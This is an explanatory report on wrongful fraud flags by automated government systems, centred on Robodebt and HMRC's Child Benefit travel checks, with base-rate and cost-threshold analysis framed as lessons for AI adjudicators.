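# Wrongful flagging by automated fraud enforcement and its lessons for AI adjudicators

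## What automated fraud enforcement is and how it reaches a person

Automated fraud enforcement is the use of software to identify people who may be receiving money or using a service without a right to it, and often to act against them. Tax offices, welfare agencies and banks rely on it. *Families criticise the cost of fixing errors over child benefit* (O'Carroll, 2025) describes how it affected a British mother, called Sally in the article. In the summer of 2024, Sally, her partner and their three children were about to fly to Italy when one of the children had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and the family never boarded. About 16 months later, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, wrote to tell her that it was stopping the payments for all three children because its records showed a one-way flight to Italy. Sally had to gather paperwork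 to prove that she had never left the country.

Those records were real, but airline data show who intended to travel, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor. A family that turns back at the gate can look just like one that emigrates. HMRC's check had put a flag on Sally's claim. A flag marks a person, claim or account as suspect, and this one was wrongful because she was entitled to the money. Statisticians call this a false positive, a legitimate case that the system marks as suspect. A false negative is a fraudulent case that the system misses.

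Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare overpayments by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year. It raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026). In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019 and told them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Banks also freeze or close accounts that their monitoring software marks as suspicious, and the customer may never learn why.

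### The stages of enforcement

A case can pass through seven stages: data, selection, threshold, action, review, appeal and repair. Agencies merge some of these or change their order, and much depends on the order.

The agency starts with what the claimant told it and what employers, airlines or other departments reported. Data matching means comparing two sets of records about the same people to find discrepancies. HMRC had good reason to want a second set for Child Benefit, because parents don't have to reconfirm a claim until the child reaches 16. A family that moves abroad and forgets or chooses not to report it can keep collecting for years. In 2021 HMRC saw that travel records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry, might reveal such families.

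Next, the software selects claims, either because two records disagree or because a claim has a high risk score, a number that ranks cases by suspected fraud or error. Someone has to set the threshold, which is how large a discrepancy or how high a score is enough to act on. In HMRC's 2024 pilot, the Home Office passed on claimants who appeared to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. A shorter threshold would have caught more emigrants but also more people on long family visits. The share of flags that turn out to be right depends on how rare fraud is as well as on the threshold.

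The claimant notices nothing until the agency acts. It may send a letter asking a question, suspend a payment, demand repayment or close an account, and these actions differ greatly in severity. When HMRC scaled up its check in August 2025, it suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, before parents could respond to its letter asking for evidence of residence.

That order also moved the burden of proof from the agency to the claimant. When an agency stops a payment before proving its case, the claimant has to prove that their claim is valid, and has to do so without the money. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* quotes one father, a Tesco employee, who said he was furious about "having to prove that I live in my own country". He pointed out that HMRC's own payroll records would have shown where he was.

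Review means that someone inside the agency looks at the case again, either before or after the agency acts. In the pilot, HMRC staff looked for signs that claimants still had a British job before contacting anyone, and dropped 12% of the matches because they found such signs. Those claimants never got a letter, and their payments continued. If review begins only when a claimant rings to complain, it can lead to the same decision, but by then the claimant has gone weeks without income, and people who don't ring get no review.

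An appeal goes to someone outside the agency, such as a tribunal or a court. Whether the agency can collect the penalty in the meantime matters as much as who hears the case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry into the Australian scheme, recommended that the welfare agency should not start or continue recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows it to. Without such a rule, a claimant can spend a year paying before winning the appeal. Individual appeals may also leave the system unchanged. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI and other algorithmic systems, in welfare and many other areas. The disputes tended to be long, with institutions denying harm, delaying or conceding a little, and the challengers' successes were often partial or reversible.

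The last stage is repair, which means restoring payments, cancelling debts, compensating people and changing whatever went wrong. Compensation can be small: by April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 to 51 claimants, or about £63 each. Deciding who was a victim can also produce false positives and false negatives at the same time. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to insiders, the Dutch finance ministry paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. Yet in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to the Dutch parliament, the responsible minister acknowledged that other parents had been waiting a long time for a full settlement.

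### Fraud and honest error

A discrepancy between two records is evidence that something is wrong, but much weaker evidence of dishonesty. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, sorts its overpayments into three groups. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives estimates for each in 2025–26. Fraud (£6.8 billion) covers cases where claimants gave wrong or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and are suspected of fraudulent intent. Claimant error (£2.0 billion) covers the same conduct without that suspicion. Official error (£1.1 billion) covers the government's own mistakes and delays.

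Roughly three pounds in every ten overpaid come from mistakes, and distinguishing the two largest groups requires a judgement about somebody's state of mind. The £6.8 billion figure is based on suspected fraud in a sample of claims, which is a much lower standard than conviction. Fraud is still the largest part of the problem on the best available estimate, and some of it is organised crime. But software that compares records cannot determine intent, since a forgotten form and a lie can produce the same mismatch.

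The line between claimant error and official error is also disputed. When claimants fail to declare income from another benefit that the DWP itself pays and has on record, the department counts the resulting overpayment as claimant error. The head of the National Audit Office has objected every year since 2018–19 because the department already had the information. The sum is small, £62 million in 2025–26, but the disagreement shows how claimants can be blamed for an agency's failure to link its own records.

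The DWP also underpaid people by an estimated £1.2 billion through official error in the same year, and claimants missed out on a further £3.7 billion through their own errors. A data match built to find overpayments will not help these people.

### Selecting a case and deciding it

An automated system may select cases for an official to examine, or it may decide a case itself and change what someone receives or owes. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry into AI, describes a range of uses between these two, in which software may gather facts, guide an official through the law, recommend an outcome or make an interim decision.

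Robodebt decided cases rather than just selecting them for review. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme's online phase involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". HMRC's travel check is harder to classify. Formally, it only selected cases. A match opened an enquiry, and staff decided afterwards whether the family was eligible. But the enquiry led to suspension automatically enough that being selected had the same immediate effect on the family's budget as being found ineligible.

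In this report, an AI adjudicator is an AI system that decides a case, or whose recommendation decides it in practice. A system that only selects cases for a person to examine is not an adjudicator. If officials approve nearly everything a system recommends, the system is the adjudicator, even if an official signs the decision letter.

### Fixed rules, learned scores and language models

The software itself comes in three main kinds, and they go wrong differently.

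With fixed rules, people write every step in advance. For example, a rule might open a case whenever the tax office's income figure exceeds the declared one. The same facts always give the same result. Anyone with access to the rules can check them, and a bad rule does the same damage to everyone it covers.

A learned risk score comes from machine learning software that uses an agency's past cases and investigators' conclusions about them to work out which features went with fraud or error. No one writes the resulting formula by hand, and it can repeat any bias in the earlier investigations.

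A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. It can read a claimant's letter or a case file and write an answer with reasons, so it could handle explanations that don't fit the boxes on a form. But its answers are also less predictable. Jie Lu, a professor who gave evidence to the Australian inquiry, noted that generative AI, which includes language models, can produce different output from the same input. Castlepoint Systems, a software company, argued to the same inquiry that language models should not be used in regulatory decisions where a mistake could hurt someone, because a decision that no one can trace from end to end is harder to contest.

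None of the main cases used a language model to make decisions. The Australian government had hoped to use AI for Robodebt, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, but Data61, the data-science arm of the national science agency, warned that the data might not be good enough. The scheme instead ran on coded rules that the Royal Commission called "extremely rigid". HMRC's travel check was a data match with a cut-off. The Dutch tax office did use machine learning for part of the period. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy. Banks commonly combine fixed rules with learned scores.

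People often call all of this AI. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, lists Robodebt as an incident and includes ABC's *Centrelink's debt recovery system lacks transparency and treated some customers unfairly* (2017) among its reports. OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, attributes the British suspensions to an AI system's "malfunction". Carney uses a stricter definition, under which AI produces predictions, recommendations or decisions "without explicit programming". Robodebt does not meet it because programmers had specified every step.

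Australian law calculates benefits by the fortnight, but Robodebt worked from annual totals. A far more capable model given the same totals would still have lacked the fortnightly figures unless someone obtained them. Calling Robodebt an AI failure is therefore misleading, because it suggests that better AI would have prevented it.

### Why agencies automate

In the United States, federal agencies estimated $186 billion of improper payments in fiscal year 2025, of which about $153 billion were overpayments, according to *Improper Payments*, an April 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. For the Earned Income Tax Credit, a tax refund for low-paid workers, the estimated improper payment rate was 32.7%. Both figures include honest mistakes as well as fraud, and the $186 billion also includes $10 billion of underpayments and $14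 billion of payments that agencies could not classify, largely because paperwork was missing or inadequate. Sums this large explain why finance ministries are receptive to anyone who offers to find the money.

HMRC had good reasons to run the travel check. It expected to save about £14 for every £1 it spent, while the British government usually looks for a return of at least £3. HMRC could also argue that a targeted check was fairer to claimants. Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, and the obvious alternative was to make all of them prove their eligibility periodically. Bothering about 24,000 families is better than bothering 6.9 million, provided that the selected families can clear themselves quickly. HMRC assumed they could, but its letter to those who had travelled to other European countries was 14 pages long and contained more than 70 questions.

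High caseloads and staff costs also lead agencies to automate. Citing the ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt, Meers, Durvasula and colleagues write in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that Australia's welfare agency had been comparing its records with the tax office's since 1991, but its staff could investigate only about 20,000 discrepancies a year. The automated scheme sent out about 20,000 letters a week, and the agency expected 783,000 assessments in its first full year.

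Fast computers account for only part of that jump. Much of the work that the agency saved now fell to the people it was investigating or was not done at all. Under the old process, a compliance officer asked the claimant for payslips, wrote to the employer if the claimant sent none, and typed the fortnightly figures into a calculator. The new process left nearly all the collecting and typing to the claimant, for income earned up to six financial years earlier, and used averaged tax data when the claimant did not reply. Meers and colleagues call the decision to accept averages "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system".

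## Turning mismatched records into debts: Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpayments of unemployment, student and parenting benefits. The department revised the programme several times, and its successor, Services Australia, lists a different official name for each version. The best known is Online Compliance Intervention, which moved the process onto a website in 2016. Every version calculated debts from averaged income.

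### From a tax record to a debt

barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a legal blog, reproduces the overview of the Royal Commission's report, which sets out the procedure. The department began with 866,857 discrepancies from the three financial years between July 2010 and June 2013. In each one, the earnings that an employer had reported to the Australian Taxation Office differed from the earnings that the person had declared while on benefit. A letter told the person to go online and explain the difference.

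If the person did not reply, agreed with the employer's figure or gave details that failed to explain the gap, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights of the period. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as though the person had earned that equal share. If Centrelink, the department's payments arm, had paid more than the new calculation allowed, the excess became a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee.

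The weak point was the recorded period of employment. Employers had to tell the tax office how much they had paid someone in a financial year (July to June in Australia), but they did not have to specify the dates worked within that year. Someone who had worked only from July to December could therefore appear in the tax record as having worked all twelve months.

Suppose a woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims no benefit (all sums here are in Australian dollars). She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on unemployment benefit with no earnings. She truthfully declares zero each fortnight, and her employer truthfully reports $20,800 for the year. The software spreads the $20,800 over 26 fortnights and gets $800 for each.

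The benefit falls as earnings rise. Assume that the first $104 of fortnightly earnings is free, that each dollar between $104 and $254 reduces the benefit by 50 cents, and that each dollar above $254 reduces it by 60 cents. The real rates depended on the payment and the year, so the result is an illustration. The calculation for each fortnight on benefit is:

0.5 × ($254 − $104) + 0.6 × ($800 − $254) = $75 + $327.60 = $402.60

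Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $5,233.80, or $5,757.18 with the penalty, although she owes nothing. If her employer had given the correct dates, the software would have put all her income in the first half of the year, when she was not claiming, and found no debt.

The same two records fit other histories too. Here are three people who each earned $20,800 in the year, were on benefit for the second half of it and declared no earnings to Centrelink:

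| What the person actually earned | True overpayment | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| $1,600 a fortnight before the claim, nothing during it | $0 | $5,233.80 |
| $800 every fortnight, all year | $5,233.80 | $5,233.80 |
| Nothing before the claim, $1,600 a fortnight during it | The whole benefit | $5,233.80 |

Averaging gives the right result only for the second person. It creates a false debt for the first and lets the third, who may well have been dishonest, keep part of the money. More careful arithmetic can't distinguish the three cases, because the records don't show when each person earned their income.

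### How often earnings are steady

The method would have done little harm if most people on benefits had been like the second person. For the Royal Commission, Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, checked whether they were, using government data on people who received benefits from 2010–11 to 2018–19. He described the results in The Conversation. The five payments he examined covered about 91% of the people Robodebt reviewed.

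Among recipients with any earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, compared with about 5% on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% on parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 90% had periods when it was over $100 a fortnight above or below their own average, and more than 80% had periods when the difference was over $200.

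People also moved on and off benefits often. About 783,000 were receiving Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and during the year about 500,000 joined and 325,000 left. Anyone who joined partway through the year because a job had ended, or left because one had begun, was in roughly the same position as the woman in the example.

Whiteford adds that since 1980 Australian governments had amended the social security law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs. One measure, Working Credit, let people keep more of their benefit when they picked up irregular work. Robodebt then treated the resulting uneven income as a sign of overpayment.

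In 2014, before the scheme began, the department compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had calculated by hand. Just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The department therefore knew that its method nearly always gave the wrong figure, although people whose debts were miscalculated could still have owed money.

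### What the compliance officers used to do

Before 2015, a mismatch was only a reason for staff to look at a file, and they chose the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. When officers wrote to an employer, they asked for "date-specific income data", according to Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on the scheme. The tax record lacked this data. Officers seldom used averages, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed that the average reflected their actual earnings.

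Under Robodebt the tax figure became the main evidence of income, and the department could act on it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. Recipients had to find out when they had earned the income, although Centrelink's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits.

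People who wanted to talk to staff had trouble reaching them. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and told officers to send callers back to the website. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

The department could have predicted what happened next from its manual trial of 2,600 people in May and June 2015. About 60% of them did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Many of the debts were years old, so letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. When people did not respond, their earnings were averaged. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged earnings, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

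Replying truthfully could also produce a false debt. The letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned, and many did so because both were correct. Nobody warned them that the software would then spread the amount over a period that was often the whole year. The debt notice did not explain how the department had calculated the sum.

The system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count one job twice if it failed to recognise two versions of an employer's name as the same business. The department put off testing the screens with users until 2017, after the full launch. Better engineering would have removed these faults but left the averaging in place.

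When critics accused the scheme of having a high error rate, the department replied that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Newspapers reported this as a "20 per cent error rate". Both interpretations overstated the system's accuracy, because the 80% included all the debts that averaging had created, so a flag looked correct if the person failed to disprove it.

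In February 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, ordered changes, including a manual step that staff had to take before the system calculated a debt by averaging. The department also stopped averaging for some months in cases where people had not completed a review. In the next version of the scheme, about 48% of the people who received a first letter ended up with no debt, which suggests that the earlier figure depended heavily on people's difficulty in replying. The department still used averaging in 52% to 66% of debt calculations from 2017–18 to 2019–20. The manual step did little for accuracy when the staff member had the same annual total and the same instruction to divide it.

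### Collection and harm

Once a debt existed, the department deducted instalments from the benefits of people still claiming. It asked former recipients to agree to a repayment plan and passed those who did not respond to private debt collectors. It could also seize their tax refunds. Many people first heard of the debt when a collector called.

Enforcement became harsher, even after the flaws were public. A law passed in late 2016 removed the six-year limit on recovering social security debts and allowed the department, in some circumstances, to stop debtors from leaving the country. In 2018 the department began charging interest more widely. That June the new minister, Michael Keenan, approved the use of travel bans against people with Robodebts and wrote, "We can go harder with this measure."

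The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts. It also examined a third death, which appears to have resulted from a discrepancy letter sent in 2017. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the Commission believed there were other such deaths. Services Australia could not supply a total, and the Commission accepted that a reliable count would be very hard to obtain. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two deaths where the family had named the scheme as a factor. His department looked into individual cases but did not review how it raised debts in response to the deaths.

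Other harm was more common and harder to count. People described feeling vilified and worn down. Some couldn't find the documents or couldn't face disputing the debt, so they paid money they didn't owe. Staff suffered too. One worker told the inquiry that they had listened to several suicide attempts over the telephone and were later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

People who really had been overpaid were also treated poorly. They could not find out what they owed or why. Nobody knows how many of the debts were too small to cover the cost of collecting them.

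### The savings that did not arrive

The government announced the scheme in the May 2015 budget as the largest part of a package that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. Later extensions raised the target, and the budgeted savings for 2014–15 to 2021–22 came to $4.772 billion. The scheme saved an estimated $406 million, less than 9% of that. It cost $971 million to run, suspend and wind up, so it lost about $565 million.

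In making the forecast, the department wrongly assumed that hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies from past years contained debts much like the ones it had already found. Its experienced officers had already picked out the most promising files each year, and according to the Royal Commission's overview, those files had probably yielded most of the money.

The scheme also failed to save on staff, because so many people needed help that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary and agency workers to respond to them.

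Ministers presented the scheme as part of a campaign against welfare fraud. The same budget package included a taskforce with seconded police officers, and politicians often mentioned the two together. According to evidence before the Royal Commission, fraud made up a minuscule part of the welfare system. Most of the people who received letters had at worst made a mistake in reporting irregular wages. In a Senate committee report reproduced in barnoldlaw (2022), one witness, a youth care worker, described rotating day, afternoon and night shifts that made accurate reporting impossible.

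### Why averaging was unlawful

The Social Security Act 1991 bases a person's benefit on their actual income in each fortnight, so that someone who earns well in spring and nothing in autumn can get help in autumn. To claim money back, the department had to be satisfied that it had overpaid the person in particular fortnights. Joel Townsend, director of Monash Law Clinics, told LSJ, a journal for lawyers, that "you can't reach a state of satisfaction as to any given past fortnight" from an annual figure.

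One section of the Act allowed a form of averaging in specified circumstances, and an average could be good evidence if the person confirmed that their pay had been regular. But the department had no authority to use an average as its only evidence.

The department's lawyers and managers argued that averaging was a "last resort", used only when people had declined the chance to supply something better, and that a decision-maker may rely on the best evidence available. The argument has some merit, because an agency that could never act without a recipient's cooperation would reward people for ignoring its letters. But the department could still require employers to provide payroll records, and it had stopped doing so routinely. The Royal Commission replied that the evidence must be capable of supporting the decision. If the best available evidence does not prove a debt, a recipient's failure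 to respond does not change that.

The scheme had two further legal defects. The letters told people they "need to" provide information, but the department had not issued them under any of the sections that allowed it to demand an answer. The 10% penalty required proof that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. The department assumed a breach wherever averaging produced a debt, so it accused people of misconduct based on an unsound inference about their income.

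Officials knew of the main problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a briefing that said the law would have to change. Any such change would have had to alter retrospectively the terms on which people had received benefits years earlier, and Parliament would probably have resisted it. The proposal that went to the Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that the department would assess income the same way as before.

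### The Amato case and the refunds of 2020

Two Federal Court cases stopped the scheme after tribunal rulings against averaging and a 2017 Ombudsman's inquiry had failed to. Madeleine Masterton filed the first case in February 2019. In March, the government's own lawyers advised that averaging could not establish her debt. The department recalculated the debt using other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

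Deanna Amato filed the second case in June 2019. Her circumstances were close to those in the worked example. She had worked full-time for the first six months of the financial year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy, a student payment, for the rest. She told the Royal Commission, in evidence quoted by The Conversation, that it was "really obvious" the department had averaged her income over the whole year.

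In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not show that a debt existed, or how large it was, without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had declared. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and soon afterwards it settled with Amato. As part of the settlement, the court declared that averaged income information from the tax office could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

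The declaration settled the question of principle, but the government had conceded the case without a contested trial, and the declaration covered only one person's debt. Everyone else had to wait for a class action, which began on the day of the announcement. The department had twice pursued its lead claimant, Katherine Prygodicz, for more than $14,000. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself. The government then agreed to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and to return what people had paid.

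The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. Only people who had already paid something received refunds, so this number is lower than Carney's count of 526,000 people with unfounded debts. The scheme closed on 30 June 2020.

### Compensation and accountability since then

Refunds did not make up for the years people had gone without their money. The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and agreed to pay $112 million in compensation, shared among some 400,000 people. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* found that 54% of recipients got less than $300 and a quarter got less than $50.

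After the Royal Commission uncovered how much officials had known, which the first settlement had not taken into account, the claimants' lawyers reopened the matter. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of $548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The settlement includes $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of $3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September that the government would legislate to exempt the payments from tax and from benefit income tests, and that claimants should receive them before the end of 2026. Without the exemption, the compensation could have counted as income and reduced a claimant's benefit.

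SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. This seems to measure redress, since it is about the sum of the two settlements and the $1.751 billion of cancelled debts, money the government never had a right to. The Royal Commission's figure, a net loss of $565 million, is the cost of operating and dismantling the scheme minus what it saved.

Holding individuals responsible took almost as long. In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* recounts that, after hundreds of complaints, the NACC's inspector found this decision flawed because the NACC's commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An investigation began in April 2025, and the NACC announced the result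 on 11 March 2026 in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, who had later become prime minister. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, it did not refer either official to prosecutors because the admissible evidence was too weak for a criminal case. Key admissions witnesses made during the investigation could not be used in court.

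## Why most flags can be wrong: rare fraud, thresholds and the cost of each error

Robodebt failed because its method could not show when people had earned their money. Even a far better check can flag more honest people than fraudsters, because honest people greatly outnumber fraudsters.

Suppose an agency receives a million benefit claims, of which 2% are fraudulent (the base rate). Its software flags 80% of the fraudulent claims (the detection rate) and 5% of the legitimate ones (the false positive rate). That makes 16,000 correct flags from the 20,000 fraudulent claims and 49,000 wrong flags from the 980,000 legitimate ones. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is therefore 16,000 out of 65,000, or about 25%.

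This system clears 95% of honest claimants, yet three out of four people it flags are honest. Confusing the two figures is an example of the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the warning about this fallacy in computer security to Stefan Axelsson, who argued in 2000 that a system for detecting intruders needs a low rate of false alarms as well as a high detection rate. According to the review, researchers still had no clear idea two decades later of how low that rate must be.

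For any base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

If the false positive rate falls from 5% to 1%, wrongful flags drop to 9,800 and precision rises to about 62%. Catching more fraud improves precision much less. Software that caught every fraudster but still flagged 5% of legitimate claims would have a precision of only 29%. At the original detection rate, reaching 90% precision would require wrongly flagging no more than about 1.8 in every thousand legitimate claims.

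An agency can reduce wrongful flags by requiring stronger evidence, but eventually it misses more fraud. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people who match a set number of suspicious attributes. As that number rises, wrongful flags fall very quickly, while detection changes little at first and then drops. Precision approaches 100% only when the system flags almost nobody.

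### How much depends on the base rate

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) does a similar calculation for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. People who went on to commit a violent offence were 4.3 times as likely to get a high-risk rating as people who did not. In a group where 17.3% reoffended violently, 47% of the high-risk ratings were right. With the same tool, 18% would be right in a group where 5% reoffended violently, and 8% in a group where 2% did.

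British benefits vary even more. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates how many claims are wrong from a sample that specialists check. Here are five of its figures for 2025–26, with the precision that software would achieve if it detected 80% of the cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the others:

| What the software looks for | Base rate | Precision |
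|---|---|---|
| Overpaid State Pension | 2% | 25% |
| Overpaid Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit) | 3% | 33% |
| Universal Credit claimants who are not eligible at all | 7% | 55% |
| Overpaid Universal Credit | 21% | 81% |
| Overpaid Pension Credit | 33% | 89% |

Sometimes most flags are right. For Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, most flags for overpayment would be right. But while 21% of claims were overpaid, only 7% of reviews found someone who should not have been on the benefit at all. A flag that is good enough to justify checking the amount may therefore be a poor reason to stop the whole payment.

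A flag may be a worse reason to accuse anyone of fraud, since these base rates include honest mistakes. Fraud in the State Pension was so rare that the department's estimate rounded to £0 million, so almost any fraud flag there would be wrong. False positive rates can also differ between groups of claimants, so the odds for some groups may be much worse than the average.

A model can do better than chance and still have low precision. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that a machine learning model for Universal Credit advances was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. If 2% of advances were fraudulent, a threefold improvement would mean that 6% of flagged advances were fraudulent.

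### A separate threshold for each action

Whether 25% is good enough depends on what the agency does with the flags. Let p be the probability that a particular claim is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of acting against a legitimate claimant, and C_FN the cost of missing a fraud. If the agency acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is better when:

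(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This follows from the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, which Elkan (2001) applied to machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out that the usual threshold of 0.5 is correct only if the two errors have equal costs.

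If wrongly suspending someone's benefit is nine times as bad as missing a fraud, the agency should suspend only when the probability of fraud is above a threshold of 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If the agency only telephones, and calling an innocent person does a ninth as much harm as missing a fraud, the threshold is 0.1.

If we apply this to the 65,000 flags in the first example and count each missed fraud as one unit of harm, suspending everyone does 441,000 units of harm to legitimate claimants to prevent 16,000. Telephoning everyone does about 5,400 units of harm and prevents the same 16,000 if the calls expose the frauds, so the agency should telephone. Suspending everyone flagged would not be justified even with the improved software, which has a precision of 62%, although the evidence against some of them might be strong enough.

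Each action therefore needs its own threshold. A score of 0.1 can justify a call, while a suspension might require 0.9 and a request for documents something in between. In principle, the threshold could also vary by person, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes for cases where the harm from an error varies. Suspension does more harm to a family without savings, so it should require stronger evidence. But the agency would have to know about the family's savings, and fraudsters would have a reason to hide theirs.

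Correct decisions can also have costs. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) derives a fuller formula for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The formula replaces C_FP with the extra cost of acting wrongly instead of correctly leaving someone alone, and C_FN with the extra cost of missing a case instead of catching it. In the paper's example, the threshold falls from 0.38 to 0.22 as the assumed risk of stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%.

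The same adjustment matters in fraud enforcement, where catching a fraudster takes staff time and may recover little. Suppose a missed fraud costs £1,000 and a wrongful action costs £900. The simple formula gives a threshold of 0.47. If the agency still loses £400 when it catches the fraud, catching it saves only £600, and the threshold rises to 0.6.

Agencies can also easily overstate the cost of waiting. If an agency can write to the claimant now and suspend payments next month, waiting risks one more month's payment. It would risk years of payments if it never looked at the claim again, but using that larger sum to justify immediate suspension makes the threshold for suspending far too low.

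All of this assumes that the score is a real probability, but a risk score of 0.9 may mean only that a claim ranks near the top of the list. Before treating the score as a probability, the agency has to check that about nine in ten past claims with that score were fraudulent.

An agency's threshold for flagging cases implies how much worse it considers a missed fraud than a wrongful flag, even if its officials have never stated that ratio and would never defend it in public. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) explains how to work out the ratio from the cases at the cut-off. If one in five of them turns out to be fraudulent, the agency is treating a missed fraud as four times as bad as a wrongful flag.

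### Who pays and who notices

The two errors differ in cost, in who bears it and in who notices. Together these differences are the error asymmetry.

A missed fraud costs the government roughly what it pays out, but a wrongful suspension can cost a household more than the sum withheld, and the harm tends to grow faster than the sum. A family with savings can manage without £100, but a family with none might buy cheaper food after the first missing payment, leave an electricity bill unpaid after the second and fall behind on rent after the third, with late fees and expensive borrowing adding to the loss. One father caught up in the Child Benefit checks told The Detail that "there are people who are surviving on those benefits" and that HMRC expected to take up to ten weeks to restore his payments after receiving his documents.

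Backdating returns the money withheld but does not undo an overdraft charge or an eviction notice. HMRC offered compensation, but claimants had to show they had suffered financial loss or distress.

Wrongly flagging a claimant does the agency little harm. The National Audit Office defines the return on counter-fraud work as the fraud and error prevented for every £1 spent on it. HMRC's forecast return of £14 for every £1 therefore left out any expense, lost time or worry the checks caused innocent claimants. For example, the calculation includes the small cost of sending a long questionnaire but not the time claimants spend answering it.

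Wrongful flags are also easy to overlook. HMRC had no direct measure of claimants' experience during its first large rollout, and it could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment. It pointed out that complaints had stayed low, but it had also handled more than 22,500 calls about the checks. People who have just spent weeks getting their payments restored may not want to write to the same office again to complain.

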